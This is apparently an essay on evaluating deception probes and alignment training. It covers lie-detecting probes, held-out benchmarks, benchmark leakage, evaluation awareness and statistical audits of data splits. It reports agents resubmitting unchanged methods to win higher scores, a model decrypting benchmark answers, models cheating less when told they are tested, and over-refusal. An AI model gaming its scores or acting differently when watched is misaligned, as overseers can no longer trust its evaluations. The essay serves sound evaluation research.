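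Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) showed in *Telling FIBS* that detectors can do much better on hidden goals. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehood. Nearly all the falsehoods were contextual, meaning that a reader could identify them from the transcript, for instance because the model misreported a tool's output. The researchers then tested the probes on models lying about a hidden goal, which no transcript reveals, and found AUROCs as high as 0.997. The probes also worked well in the setting that Cooney and colleagues used.

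In one comparison, two models used the same words to deny having a particular goal. The denial was true for one model and false for the other, and the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Wording can't explain this result, but familiarity with the goal might, since only the lying model had been trained to pursue it. A test can rule out that explanation by including honest statements about the hidden goal from the model that has it.

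The result is strong evidence that probes trained on simple falsehoods can transfer to hidden goals. It also suggests that some earlier failures came from narrow training data or weak probes. But Hollinsworth and colleagues changed the amount of data, its variety, and the type of probe, so their best probe's high score doesn't show which change mattered most.

### What the test has to vary

In many deception datasets, honest replies follow one system prompt and lies follow another, as when von Klinski and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B's normal answers with its role-played falsehoods. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. The AUROC of a probe that reads the model's activations at its answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The AUROC of another probe, trained on contradictions of information in the prompt, barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901.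 Its training data already included true and false replies to the same prompts.

A test can expose other shortcuts in the same way, by including cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer:

| What the probe may have learned | Cases that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Whether two names belong together | Negated statements, about facts absent from training |
| Whether the text is probable | True statements that are improbable in their context |
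| Whether a prompt asked for deception | True and false replies to the same prompt |
| Whether the reply follows instructions | True replies that break an instruction and false ones that follow it |
| Whether the model agrees with the user | Honest agreement as well as flattery |
| How a lie is worded | Identical replies that are honest in one context and lies in another |

Bajwa and Poesio use the last two methods. In 29% of the honest examples in their sycophancy data, the user was right and the model agreed. In their small deception test set, both examples in each pair have the same question and answer, and only the background information in the system prompt makes one answer a lie.

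As with VQA-CP, these cases should supplement ordinary ones, not replace them. If every true reply in a test breaks an instruction, a probe that detects disobedience will score perfectly. A probe has to do well on both kinds of case, preferably with the same threshold for both.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple true and false statements, including negated ones, and on questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer. The probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on all three of their shortcut tests, but they had designed its training data to remove those shortcuts. Its AUROC of 0.976 on true and false answers after the same character prompt is more informative, because the training data contained no such characters.

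A probe can pass every known shortcut test and still fail to detect lies. With another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three shortcut tests, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, presumably because of a shortcut those tests didn't cover. Before calling a score evidence of lie detection, developers should therefore also keep at least one type of lie out of training, tuning and probe selection, and score the finished detector on it once.

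## Testing whether alignment training generalizes

Alignment training, unlike fitting a probe, changes the language model itself, for example by fine-tuning it on honest answers. Developers then want to know whether the better behaviour extends to situations that were not in the training data.

Distributional bias is rarely a concern in these tests, because developers usually test a trained model on benchmarks that others collected independently. They also tend to compare the model with the version from before alignment training on the same questions, rather than with chance.

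Shared templates, shortcuts and selection can still bias tests of alignment training. A model trained on data in a benchmark's format may behave well only in that format. If a test contains only harmful requests, a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. A developer who tries many training methods and reports the best score will probably overstate how good that method is, even if the training data contains no test questions.

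### An automated search for training methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to search for training methods. The researchers chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and paired each with a small open model that exhibited it. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score. Nine of the ten searches produced between 151 and 221 methods, and the other produced 44.

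Each failure had three to five hill-climbing benchmarks, whose scores the agents tried to raise, and one held-out benchmark, which they never saw. A method was disqualified if it made the model much worse at ordinary tasks, as measured by three capability benchmarks covering general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. This check was loose because each benchmark had only 200 or 300 questions, so a method failed only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them.

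The study measures improvement as the share of the available headroom that a method closes:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

Headroom is the gap between the baseline, which is the untrained model's score, and a perfect score of 1. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of its headroom, and a model that gets worse has closed a negative fraction. The same gain closes more of the headroom when the baseline is higher. A gain of 0.1 closes 20% of it from a baseline of 0.5, but 50% from a baseline of 0.8.

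Chen and colleagues combine the hill-climbing benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of the three values. A method that closes 90% of the headroom on two benchmarks and 5% on the third has an ordinary average of 62% but a geometric mean of 34%. If any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero. An agent therefore can't score well by improving on only the easiest benchmark.

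The held-out data was stored under a separate user account that only the scoring program could read. In their briefing, agents were told the names of the hill-climbing benchmarks and that an unnamed held-out benchmark existed. They received only an overall score for each hill-climbing benchmark, not the test questions, and a monitoring model rejected code that used benchmark data.

These measures protect the test questions, but an agent could still guess which benchmarks are held out. Most of the held-out benchmarks are public, the agents could search the web, and Claude Opus 4.8 may have read about the benchmarks during its training. For example, an agent working on jailbreaks could reasonably suspect that a well-known jailbreak benchmark is held out if its briefing doesn't mention it.

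### How different the held-out benchmarks are

Chen and colleagues set two criteria for a held-out benchmark. It had to use new scenarios or a new domain, and it had to test the same mechanism as the hill-climbing benchmarks. Five of the ten choices show how much the first criterion allowed the distance to vary:

| Failure | Hill-climbing benchmarks | Held-out benchmark | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
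| Power seeking | Text-adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, and InstrumentalEval | Other games from MACHIAVELLI | The games |
| Privacy violation | Three privacy benchmarks, including PrivaCI-Bench | The part of PrivaCI-Bench on European data-protection law | The regulation |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench | The dataset and the incentive to deceive |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench and two sets from JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | The type of jailbreak and the grading |
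| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection and two sets from Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | The dataset and the format, which involves software tools |

The power-seeking test uses a group split by game. This guards against gains from memorising individual games, but a method could still benefit from learning behaviour that suits MACHIAVELLI in general. The prompt-injection test is much more demanding because it changes both the source and the format.

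The requirement to keep the same mechanism narrows all ten tests. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and obeying an instruction to lie as different mechanisms, so a deception test could not switch from one to the other. This is sensible if the aim is to find out whether a fix works beyond familiar scenarios. But many of the probes in the previous section failed to transfer between kinds of lie, and a good score on DeceptionBench is not evidence that the trained model would pass that harder test.

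### Gains with several benchmarks and with one

For all ten failures, the method with the best hill-climbing score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect outside the benchmarks they were optimized for, ten improvements out of ten would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times. This is strong evidence that the training helped beyond those benchmarks, although an untrained model is easy to beat.

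The result depended on optimizing several benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues ran one team of agents on prompt injection with Open-Prompt-Injection as the only scored benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On the two Tensor Trust benchmarks, which the team had not optimized for, it closed 2.0% of the headroom on one and increased it by 11.9% on the other.

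The same method closed 69.4% of the headroom on InjecAgent, the designated held-out benchmark. But one held-out benchmark is only one sample of the situations a fix might face. A developer who looked only at InjecAgent would have concluded that the method generalized well, and missed that it did almost nothing on one unseen benchmark and made the model worse on another.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks used three teams of eight agents, and each team optimized for a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not used. Each method raised the score on one benchmark and lowered it on the other two, and its average change was within 0.03 of zero.

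Optimizing a single benchmark also encouraged the agents to raise scores by making the model refuse too many requests. On HarmBench, the methods that failed a separate over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the headroom, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst case, the trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. A held-out benchmark of harmful requests would not detect this over-refusal.

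Chen and colleagues recommend optimizing for as many benchmarks as possible. This probably produces better methods, but it leaves fewer benchmarks to hold out.

### The best of 150 methods

Regardless of the choice of benchmarks, the agents' winning scores are too high because the highest of many noisy scores tends to have a positive error. Suppose a developer tries 150 equally good methods, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error. Any one score has a 0.6% chance of being at least 2.5 standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of the 150 is that high is 61%. On average, the best score is about 2.6 standard errors above the true value.

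Suppose 150 methods are tested on three benchmarks of 200 questions each, which is about the average size in the study. The untrained model scores 50% on each benchmark, and every method's true score is 75%, so every method closes half of the headroom. The standard error of a method's combined score is then about 3.5 percentage points of headroom. The top-scoring method would appear to close about 59% of the headroom instead of 50%, although it is no better than the other 149.

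The error in the study itself is probably smaller. All the methods for a given failure were tested on the same questions, so a set that happened to be easy would raise every score without favouring any method. If this shared luck accounts for half the variance of the errors, the winner's score is too high by 1.9 standard errors on average, instead of 2.6. The methods also differed in quality. If their true scores vary three times as widely as the errors, the winner came first mostly because it is better, and its score is too high by only about 0.8 standard errors.

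Luck can also come from the random seed used in training, not just from the choice of questions. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models five times, changing only the random seed, and measured what share of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A search that trains each method once will tend to pick lucky seeds as well as good methods, so some of the gain may disappear when someone trains the method again.

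Some of the agents tried to exploit this luck. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cheating attempts among 1,601 methods. In 26 of these attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one resubmission reached the top three for its failure, and none became the reported method. Ten of the 39 attempts used training data that copied a benchmark's format, and none of these reached the top three.

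Selection also complicates the study's comparison with human experts. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers contributed at most seven ideas per failure. The best of seven equally good ideas would score about 1.35 standard errors too high on average, roughly half the figure for the best of 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that the researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so they don't treat the comparison as direct.

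### When a held-out benchmark becomes a validation set

Picking the method with the highest score on a test favors methods that got lucky on that test, which inflates the winner's score. On a fresh test, luck is as likely to hurt the method as help it, so its average score equals its true value. Chen and colleagues picked the ten methods by their hill-climbing scores alone, so the methods' held-out gains are more trustworthy than those scores.

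Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods for each failure, and tested the one with the highest score further. They call the benchmark a validation set because a method's score is no longer an unbiased estimate once it has been used to choose that method. With three equally good candidates and 200 questions, the chosen method's score would be too high by only about three points on average. This error would grow if a developer reused the benchmark for every new version of a model.

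Some of the further tests weren't completely fresh either. Chen and colleagues applied the chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times as large as the originals, and the gains persisted, but they measured these gains on the same held-out benchmark. A method that won because it happened to suit those questions would probably keep some of that advantage with a larger model.

The study's actual test is an automated audit called Petri. One language model invents a scenario meant to provoke the failure and talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns. It then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Chen and colleagues didn't use the audit to choose any of these methods, so a good score can't be a result of selection. Models trained with the chosen methods scored better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

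The audit also shows how much the search itself achieved. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by hill-climbing score and audited four from different parts of the ranking, with 100 conversations each:

| Method | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
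| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For deception, the method near the bottom of the ranking had a positive hill-climbing score but was significantly worse than no training. Most of the improvement came by the middle of the ranking, and the top method was about as safe as the middle one. Chen and colleagues suggest that hill-climbing on these benchmarks may not improve safety any further, that such small models may be near their limit, or that safety is still improving but too slowly to detect with four methods. Selection may also contribute, since part of the top method's lead on the hill-climbing benchmarks is luck that would not carry over to the audit.

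An audit is a held-out test only while nobody optimizes for its scores. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using scores from the Petri audit as the target. After more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the audit's scores, the 65% may be biased upward in the same way as the other optimized scores.

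### Test questions in the training data

Even if a benchmark played no part in choosing a method, the model may have been trained on the benchmark's questions and answers. Developers train base models on huge collections of web text, which can include published benchmarks.

In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported direct evidence of this in public base models. The researchers gave each of four models a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which appeared in the prompt.

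ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of those in GSM8K, the arithmetic test in Chen and colleagues' capability check. In one case it copied a typing error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 0.8%. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is harsh because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorised. But the matching rule misses leaks that the model paraphrases, so there could be more leakage than it detects.

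Leaks may also occur in later training. On nine of 63 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests, although these rules were in neither the instructions nor the output of its tools. The same happened with its predecessor on one task.

All 20 benchmarks test capability, so the extent of leakage in refusal and honesty tests is unknown. If a base model has memorised part of a safety benchmark, its scores will be higher both before and after alignment training, so the leak can't create a gain by itself. Leakage is a greater threat when researchers compare models from different developers, or when the alignment data includes the benchmark's questions.

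A model with internet access can find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this happening on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, after its answers had spread through papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Questions written after training has finished cannot have leaked into the training data. OpenAI's amendment to the GPT-6 Astra system card matters because it clarifies which alignment evaluations OpenAI constructed after training. Without that clarification, "held out" could mean only that the developer kept the questions out of the fine-tuning data but still used the scores to choose between versions of the model. Developers should state in the system card which meaning they intend.

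### Models that recognise a test

Even with new questions, a model may be able to tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench*, a September 2026 benchmark for measuring it, explains that the resulting error can go in either direction: a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

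The ability to recognise tests seems to be common. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to separate test prompts from deployment prompts, and at the best layer the probes had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. Such a probe might partly be detecting the style of benchmark questions, but a model could use the same cue. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that, across 37 open models, how well a model detected tests depended more on instruction tuning than on size. Alignment training could therefore improve both a model's behaviour and its ability to recognise a test.

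It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour:

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

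The newer model cheated less often in both conditions, by 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. Awareness can therefore distort a comparison between two models as well as their individual scores. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved the scores substantially in opposite directions. This may help to explain peralice's result, because the added line mentioned what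 the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark.

Other studies have found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites 2025 work by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%, and a 2026 study in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same as usual. The 2025 result may not apply to current models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that the card gives little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse. Readers can't correct the audit scores without that information.

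Developers can at least check whether their tests look different from ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so during ordinary use. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak evaluation, which suggests that the jailbreak prompts looked artificial. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

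### Making tests more like deployment

In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) argues that developers should filter descriptions of specific evaluations and training environments out of the training data for potentially dangerous models. This would also reduce leakage. Cam says the argument rests mainly on intuition and that experiments are still under way.

OpenAI has tried to make the test more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes real conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying details, and replays their openings to a new model before its release. Because the prompts come from real use, the model has fewer clues that it is in a test, and the results should be closer to the failure rates that users will encounter. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* contrasts this with the usual mix of artificial,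 handwritten and deliberately difficult prompts, and reports that the method has revealed blind spots in older evaluations.

Replayed conversations can't replace held-out benchmarks, however. Like any random sample of ordinary use, they include few dangerous requests, and because they are old, they include few uses that only a more capable model makes possible. A held-out benchmark is also practical to run on every candidate method, which is how Chen and colleagues discovered that optimizing a single benchmark produced fixes that didn't generalize. A developer can use benchmarks to reject methods that fail on unfamiliar cases, then replay real conversations to estimate how often a model trained with one of the remaining methods will fail in use.

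## Auditing a split before trusting the score

Suppose a team trains a probe to detect harmful requests and reports an accuracy of 38%. The data are 200 prompts in 100 contrast pairs, with 25 pairs from each of four sources. The team used ten-fold cross-validation and randomly assigned five prompts from each source to each fold.

A coin toss would get about 100 prompts right, but the probe got 76. The cause could be luck, distributional bias, divided pairs, a reversed shortcut or anti-learning, and each needs a different fix. The audit below starts with the checks that take the least work, several of which don't need a trained model. In this invented example, the simple predictors' scores are calculated, but the probe's results are made up to show how to read each check.

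### The claim and the inventory

The first step is to write down what the score should show and what has to be new in the test. This team wants to detect new requests from the same four sources, so the unit is the pair. If the claim were about new sources, the unit would be the source, and the team would have only four. No later check can replace this step, because even a split with no flaws can test the wrong claim.

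Next, the team lists every prompt with its pair, its source, any template or paraphrase it shares with others, and who or what wrote it. The list shows that a prompt's partner is in the training set 45 times out of 49, or 92% of the time. The list includes only links that someone recorded or that a text comparison can detect, and it doesn't show how much those links affected the score.

### Predictors that should know nothing

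The team then replaces the probe with predictors that have no useful information and runs them on the same folds. Each should score 50%, but because of distributional bias, a majority vote averages about 42% on folds of this kind.

A predictor that uses only the source does even worse. If a fold takes three harmful prompts and two harmless ones from a source, 22 harmful and 23 harmless prompts from that source remain for training. The predictor therefore labels all five held-out prompts harmless and gets two right. It never gets more than two of the five right, and its accuracy averages 32%.

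The reported 38% lies between these two scores, so it is no longer surprising. A probe that had learned only to recognise the four sources could have scored lower. If each fold contained whole pairs, both predictors would score exactly 50%. For a pooled AUROC, the equivalent check is to score the predictor from Austin and colleagues that outputs the training mean.

These predictors ignore the text, so they can't detect divided pairs, but a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training prompt can. It would score about 4% here if every prompt most resembled its partner. A real probe wouldn't copy the partner's label every time, but doing so on about a quarter of the prompts would be enough to lower an otherwise useless probe's score to 38%.

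### What file metadata can predict

A predictor that uses only metadata can expose shortcuts that a majority vote misses. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) tests one on a public collection of children's chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. The classifier used image dimensions, file size, compression settings and similar properties, but not the image itself. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 under five-fold cross-validation within the training data and 0.496 on the official test set.

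The files for the two labels must have been stored or processed differently in the training data, and that difference didn't carry over to the test set. A researcher who merged the two sets and split them again at random would have put the shortcut in both the new training set and the new test set. Two published studies that pooled the images this way reported accuracies of 0.937 and 0.988. Vangala and colleagues don't prove that any image classifier used the file properties, but a high score on a random split of the pooled images can't rule out that one did.

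They also trained a classifier to tell which set an image came from. Its AUROC was 0.697, compared with 0.503 after they shuffled the set labels and 0.542 when they applied it to their own training and validation sets. Among healthy X-rays alone, it reached 0.898. This check can show that two sets differ, but it can't show why. A search found no near-duplicates between the training and test sets, so copied images are unlikely to explain the results.

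For prompts, the metadata might include length, punctuation, language, row number, and the model that wrote the text. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue*, controlled for such features in a test for replies that sound supportive but reinforce a user's distorted thinking. They wrote a harmful, a neutral and a productive reply to each of 500 messages, matched them for length and supportive tone, and kept all three replies to a message on the same side of the split.

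On the task of spotting harmful replies, metadata alone gave a macro F1 of 0.400. A predictor that always answers "not harmful" would get the same score when a third of the replies are harmful, so the metadata didn't help. Surface style gave 0.483 and word counts 0.503, so the matching may have left some cues in place. The best detector scored 0.649, which is more fairly compared with these scores than with zero.

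Such a baseline can undermine a whole line of research, such as membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that simple methods with no access to the model can reliably separate training texts from other texts in current test sets. The paper recommends test sets with a random train-test split. This suits the task because the label is which side of the split a text was on, so the two sides need to be alike in every other way.

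### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures what the whole procedure produces when the labels mean nothing. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the analysis, records the score, and does this many times. For a score that seems high, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If a score seems low, the researcher counts how many shuffled scores are at least as low. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

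The test remains valid even if the split biases the score, because the same bias affects the shuffled runs. *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about biased accuracy estimates. But the test doesn't remove the bias from the reported accuracy.

The shuffle has to preserve the structure of the data. For contrast pairs, the team swaps the two labels in each pair with probability one half, which keeps every pair and the overall label balance intact. If a family also contained paraphrases, their labels would have to change together.

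Comparing this shuffle with a freer one helps separate two causes. Suppose shuffling the labels freely within each source gives an average accuracy of 46%, while swapping them within pairs gives 31%. The free shuffle breaks the link between partners and opposite labels, so the four points it falls below 50% come from the label mix. The further 15 points come from dividing pairs between the training and test sets.

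The probe's real score of 38% is higher than most of the scores from swapped labels. If 59 of 999 swaps reach 38%, the p-value is 0.06. This is weak evidence that the probe has picked up a real difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, even though its accuracy is well below 50%.

The shift can also go upward. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) studied classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from repeated voice recordings. In one test, each of 22 people had recordings on both sides of the split. Shuffling the diagnoses between people, while giving all of a person's recordings the same label, produced an average AUROC of 0.95. The score with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled scores, so the classifier was mostly recognising voices.

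### Rerunning everything that uses a label

A shuffled run must repeat every step that uses the labels, including the choice of model. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) simulated studies in which an analyst picked the best of eight pipelines and there was no real effect. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm 5% of the time. The false alarm rate was 24% when the shuffled runs used only the winning pipeline, and 4% when they repeated the search.

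Making the folds can be one of these steps. Alve first reused the original stratified folds for every shuffle, and the average shuffled AUROC was 0.471. Making new folds from each set of shuffled labels raised it to 0.499. After shuffling, the original folds no longer had matching label proportions, so distributional bias is a likely cause of the lower average. A reference distribution that is too low makes the real result look better than it is.

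Rerunning an analysis on shuffled data doesn't account for choices made before the test was planned, such as trying several layers and keeping the best. Alve's remedy is to fix the analysis in advance or test on new participants. Repeating an analysis 999 times is easy for a small probe but usually impractical when each run fine-tunes a language model.

A permutation test also doesn't distinguish a real signal from a shortcut. If harmful prompts are longer, a classifier can use length to score higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones. The test can miss a real signal, too. In simulations with 40 cases and 23 features, Rosenblatt and colleagues found that cross-validated accuracy detected differences less often than tests that compare the two groups directly. A team that only wants to know whether activations differ between lies and honest replies should consider such a test before concluding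 that they don't.

### Repairing the folds

The team now makes five folds of 20 pairs, each containing five pairs from every source. The majority vote and the source predictor both score 50%, and so does the average run with swapped labels. The probe's accuracy rises to 61%. Only six of the 999 runs with swapped labels score at least that high, so the p-value is 0.007.

If accuracy had risen only to about 50%, within the usual range of the swapped scores, the data would have given no evidence of a signal. If it had stayed near 38%, neither the label mix nor the divided pairs could have been the main cause, and a reversed shortcut or anti-learning would have been more likely.

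The probe's overall accuracy is 61%, but it is right on 68%, 66% and 70% of the prompts from three sources and on 40% of those from the fourth.

### Controls through the same pipeline

To find out why, the team can use the method from *The Same Analysis Approach* and run other variables through the pipeline in place of the real data. These can be design features, such as source or position in a pair; extra measurements, such as prompt length; or pure noise. As a positive control, the team can supply the label itself as a feature. Accuracy should then be 100%, and anything less suggests a coding error.

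An ordinary comparison of averages can miss a problem that the cross-validated pipeline would reveal. In the balanced brain-imaging example from the section on related prompts, the two conditions have identical average reaction times, so a t-test finds no difference. Running the same reaction times through the cross-validated pipeline gives 0% accuracy, which exposes the problem.

Görgen and colleagues also describe a fault that only the noise control would make obvious. In their experiment, people pressed a left button 12 times per run and a right button three times, and the analysts averaged the brain activity for each button. When they replaced the brain data with noise, the final test was significant in 33% of 10,000 simulations instead of the expected 5%. An average of three trials varies more than an average of 12, and a linear classifier can use that difference. Using equal numbers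 of trials reduced the rate to 5.4%.

A probe that averages activations over all the tokens in a prompt could have a similar problem if harmless prompts are shorter, because averages over fewer tokens vary more. Generating noise for each token and then averaging it would reveal the problem. Shuffling the labels of the finished averages wouldn't, because shuffling breaks the link between the extra variation and the label.

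In the worked audit, the team tests word count as the only predictor on the repaired folds. It is 70%, 72% and 68% accurate on the first three sources but 30% accurate on the fourth, because the harmful prompt is usually the longer one in the first three and the shorter one in the fourth. Its overall accuracy is 60%, almost as high as the probe's.

Length could explain both scores, though this doesn't prove that the probe uses it. To test this, the team rewrites the prompts so that both prompts in each pair have the same number of words. The probe's accuracy then falls to 53% (p = 0.25), so there is no longer good evidence that it detects harm.

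Running many controls produces false alarms. With 40 irrelevant variables and a 5% threshold, about two will look suspicious by chance. Görgen and colleagues suggest keeping the normal threshold for a few likely confounds and correcting for multiple tests among the rest. They also recommend starting the controls before data collection, when a faulty design is still easy to change.

### Fold size and training size

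Changing the number of folds can also help explain a below-chance score. On the 200 prompts, a majority vote scores 0% under leave-one-out, about 42% with ten random folds and 47% with two. The copying classifier scores 0%, 4% and 24% in the same three settings. Both scores move closer to chance with larger folds, so this check can suggest that the split is at fault, but it can't show whether the cause is the label mix or pairs divided between training and test.

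Anti-learning often produces the opposite pattern, as in the win-loss game, because larger folds leave less training data. It can also persist at every size, so a flat curve doesn't rule it out.

Fold size and training size normally change together. To separate their effects, the team can keep the same test folds and drop random pairs from the training sets. An ordinary probe should start near chance and improve as it gets more data. Wu and Wei found this pattern when they trained probes to judge whether statements were true, and the amount of data needed depended heavily on the language model.

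Their fitted curves imply that 160 labels, the size of each training set in the repaired audit, would give an AUROC of about 0.68 with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and about 0.51 with the half-billion-parameter version. The larger model needed 240 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance, and the smaller one needed 8,200. The team's 53% may therefore reflect a shortage of data, so it doesn't show that the activations contain no information about harm.

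### New cases

The last check is to test the finished probe on independently collected pairs. This removes distributional bias and divided pairs, if none of the new pairs are related to the old ones. If accuracy were still about 38%, and earlier checks had ruled out reversed shortcuts and coding errors, anti-learning would become a serious possibility.

Even then, the team would need about 135 new pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 38% accuracy from 50%, assuming the two prompts in each pair were always classified correctly or incorrectly together. If the same people write the new pairs in the same way, the harmful prompts may again be longer, and a result that depends on this shortcut will look like a successful replication.

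### Error bars

Varoquaux gives rough bounds for the accuracy of a two-class predictor under cross-validation. About 90% of errors should fall within these ranges:

| Cases | Range of error |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

Correlated cases or an unstable classifier can make the errors larger. With 200 prompts, a five-point difference between two probes could easily be noise.

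Folds share training data, so the spread across them understates the uncertainty in the results. In Varoquaux's simulations with 100 cases, the usual calculation gave ±7.4 points for leave-one-out, when the real uncertainty was ±10.3. For 50 random splits that each held out 20% of the cases, it gave ±2.0, when the real uncertainty was ±8.1.

The standard formula for a proportion's confidence interval is also unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions. If a filter catches all 20 attacks in a test, the formula gives 100% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 84% to 100%.

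Related prompts add a further error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which take account of how similar the results are within each group:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*).

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i*, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

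Clustering by contrast pair can raise or lower the standard error. If a probe always gets both prompts in a pair right or both wrong, 100 pairs count as only 100 independent cases, and the standard error at 50% accuracy is 5 points instead of the 3.5 expected from 200 independent prompts. If the probe always gives both prompts the same label, it gets exactly one right in every pair, so its accuracy is always 50% and the clustered standard error is zero.

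The bootstrap is another way to get an interval. It repeatedly draws a new sample from the data with replacement and recalculates the score. The team should draw whole pairs, or whole sources if the claim is about new sources. With only four sources, though, it is more honest to report the four results separately.

In Alve's simulations of data with many records per person and no real effect, a test based on resampling individual records found an effect 68% to 80% of the time. Resampling people reduced this to 10% to 17%, still above the intended 5%, because the method didn't repeat the training. The permutation test found an effect 2.5% to 10% of the time. A bootstrap over pairs is therefore useful for showing a plausible range, but the permutation test is the better guide to whether the probe beats chance.

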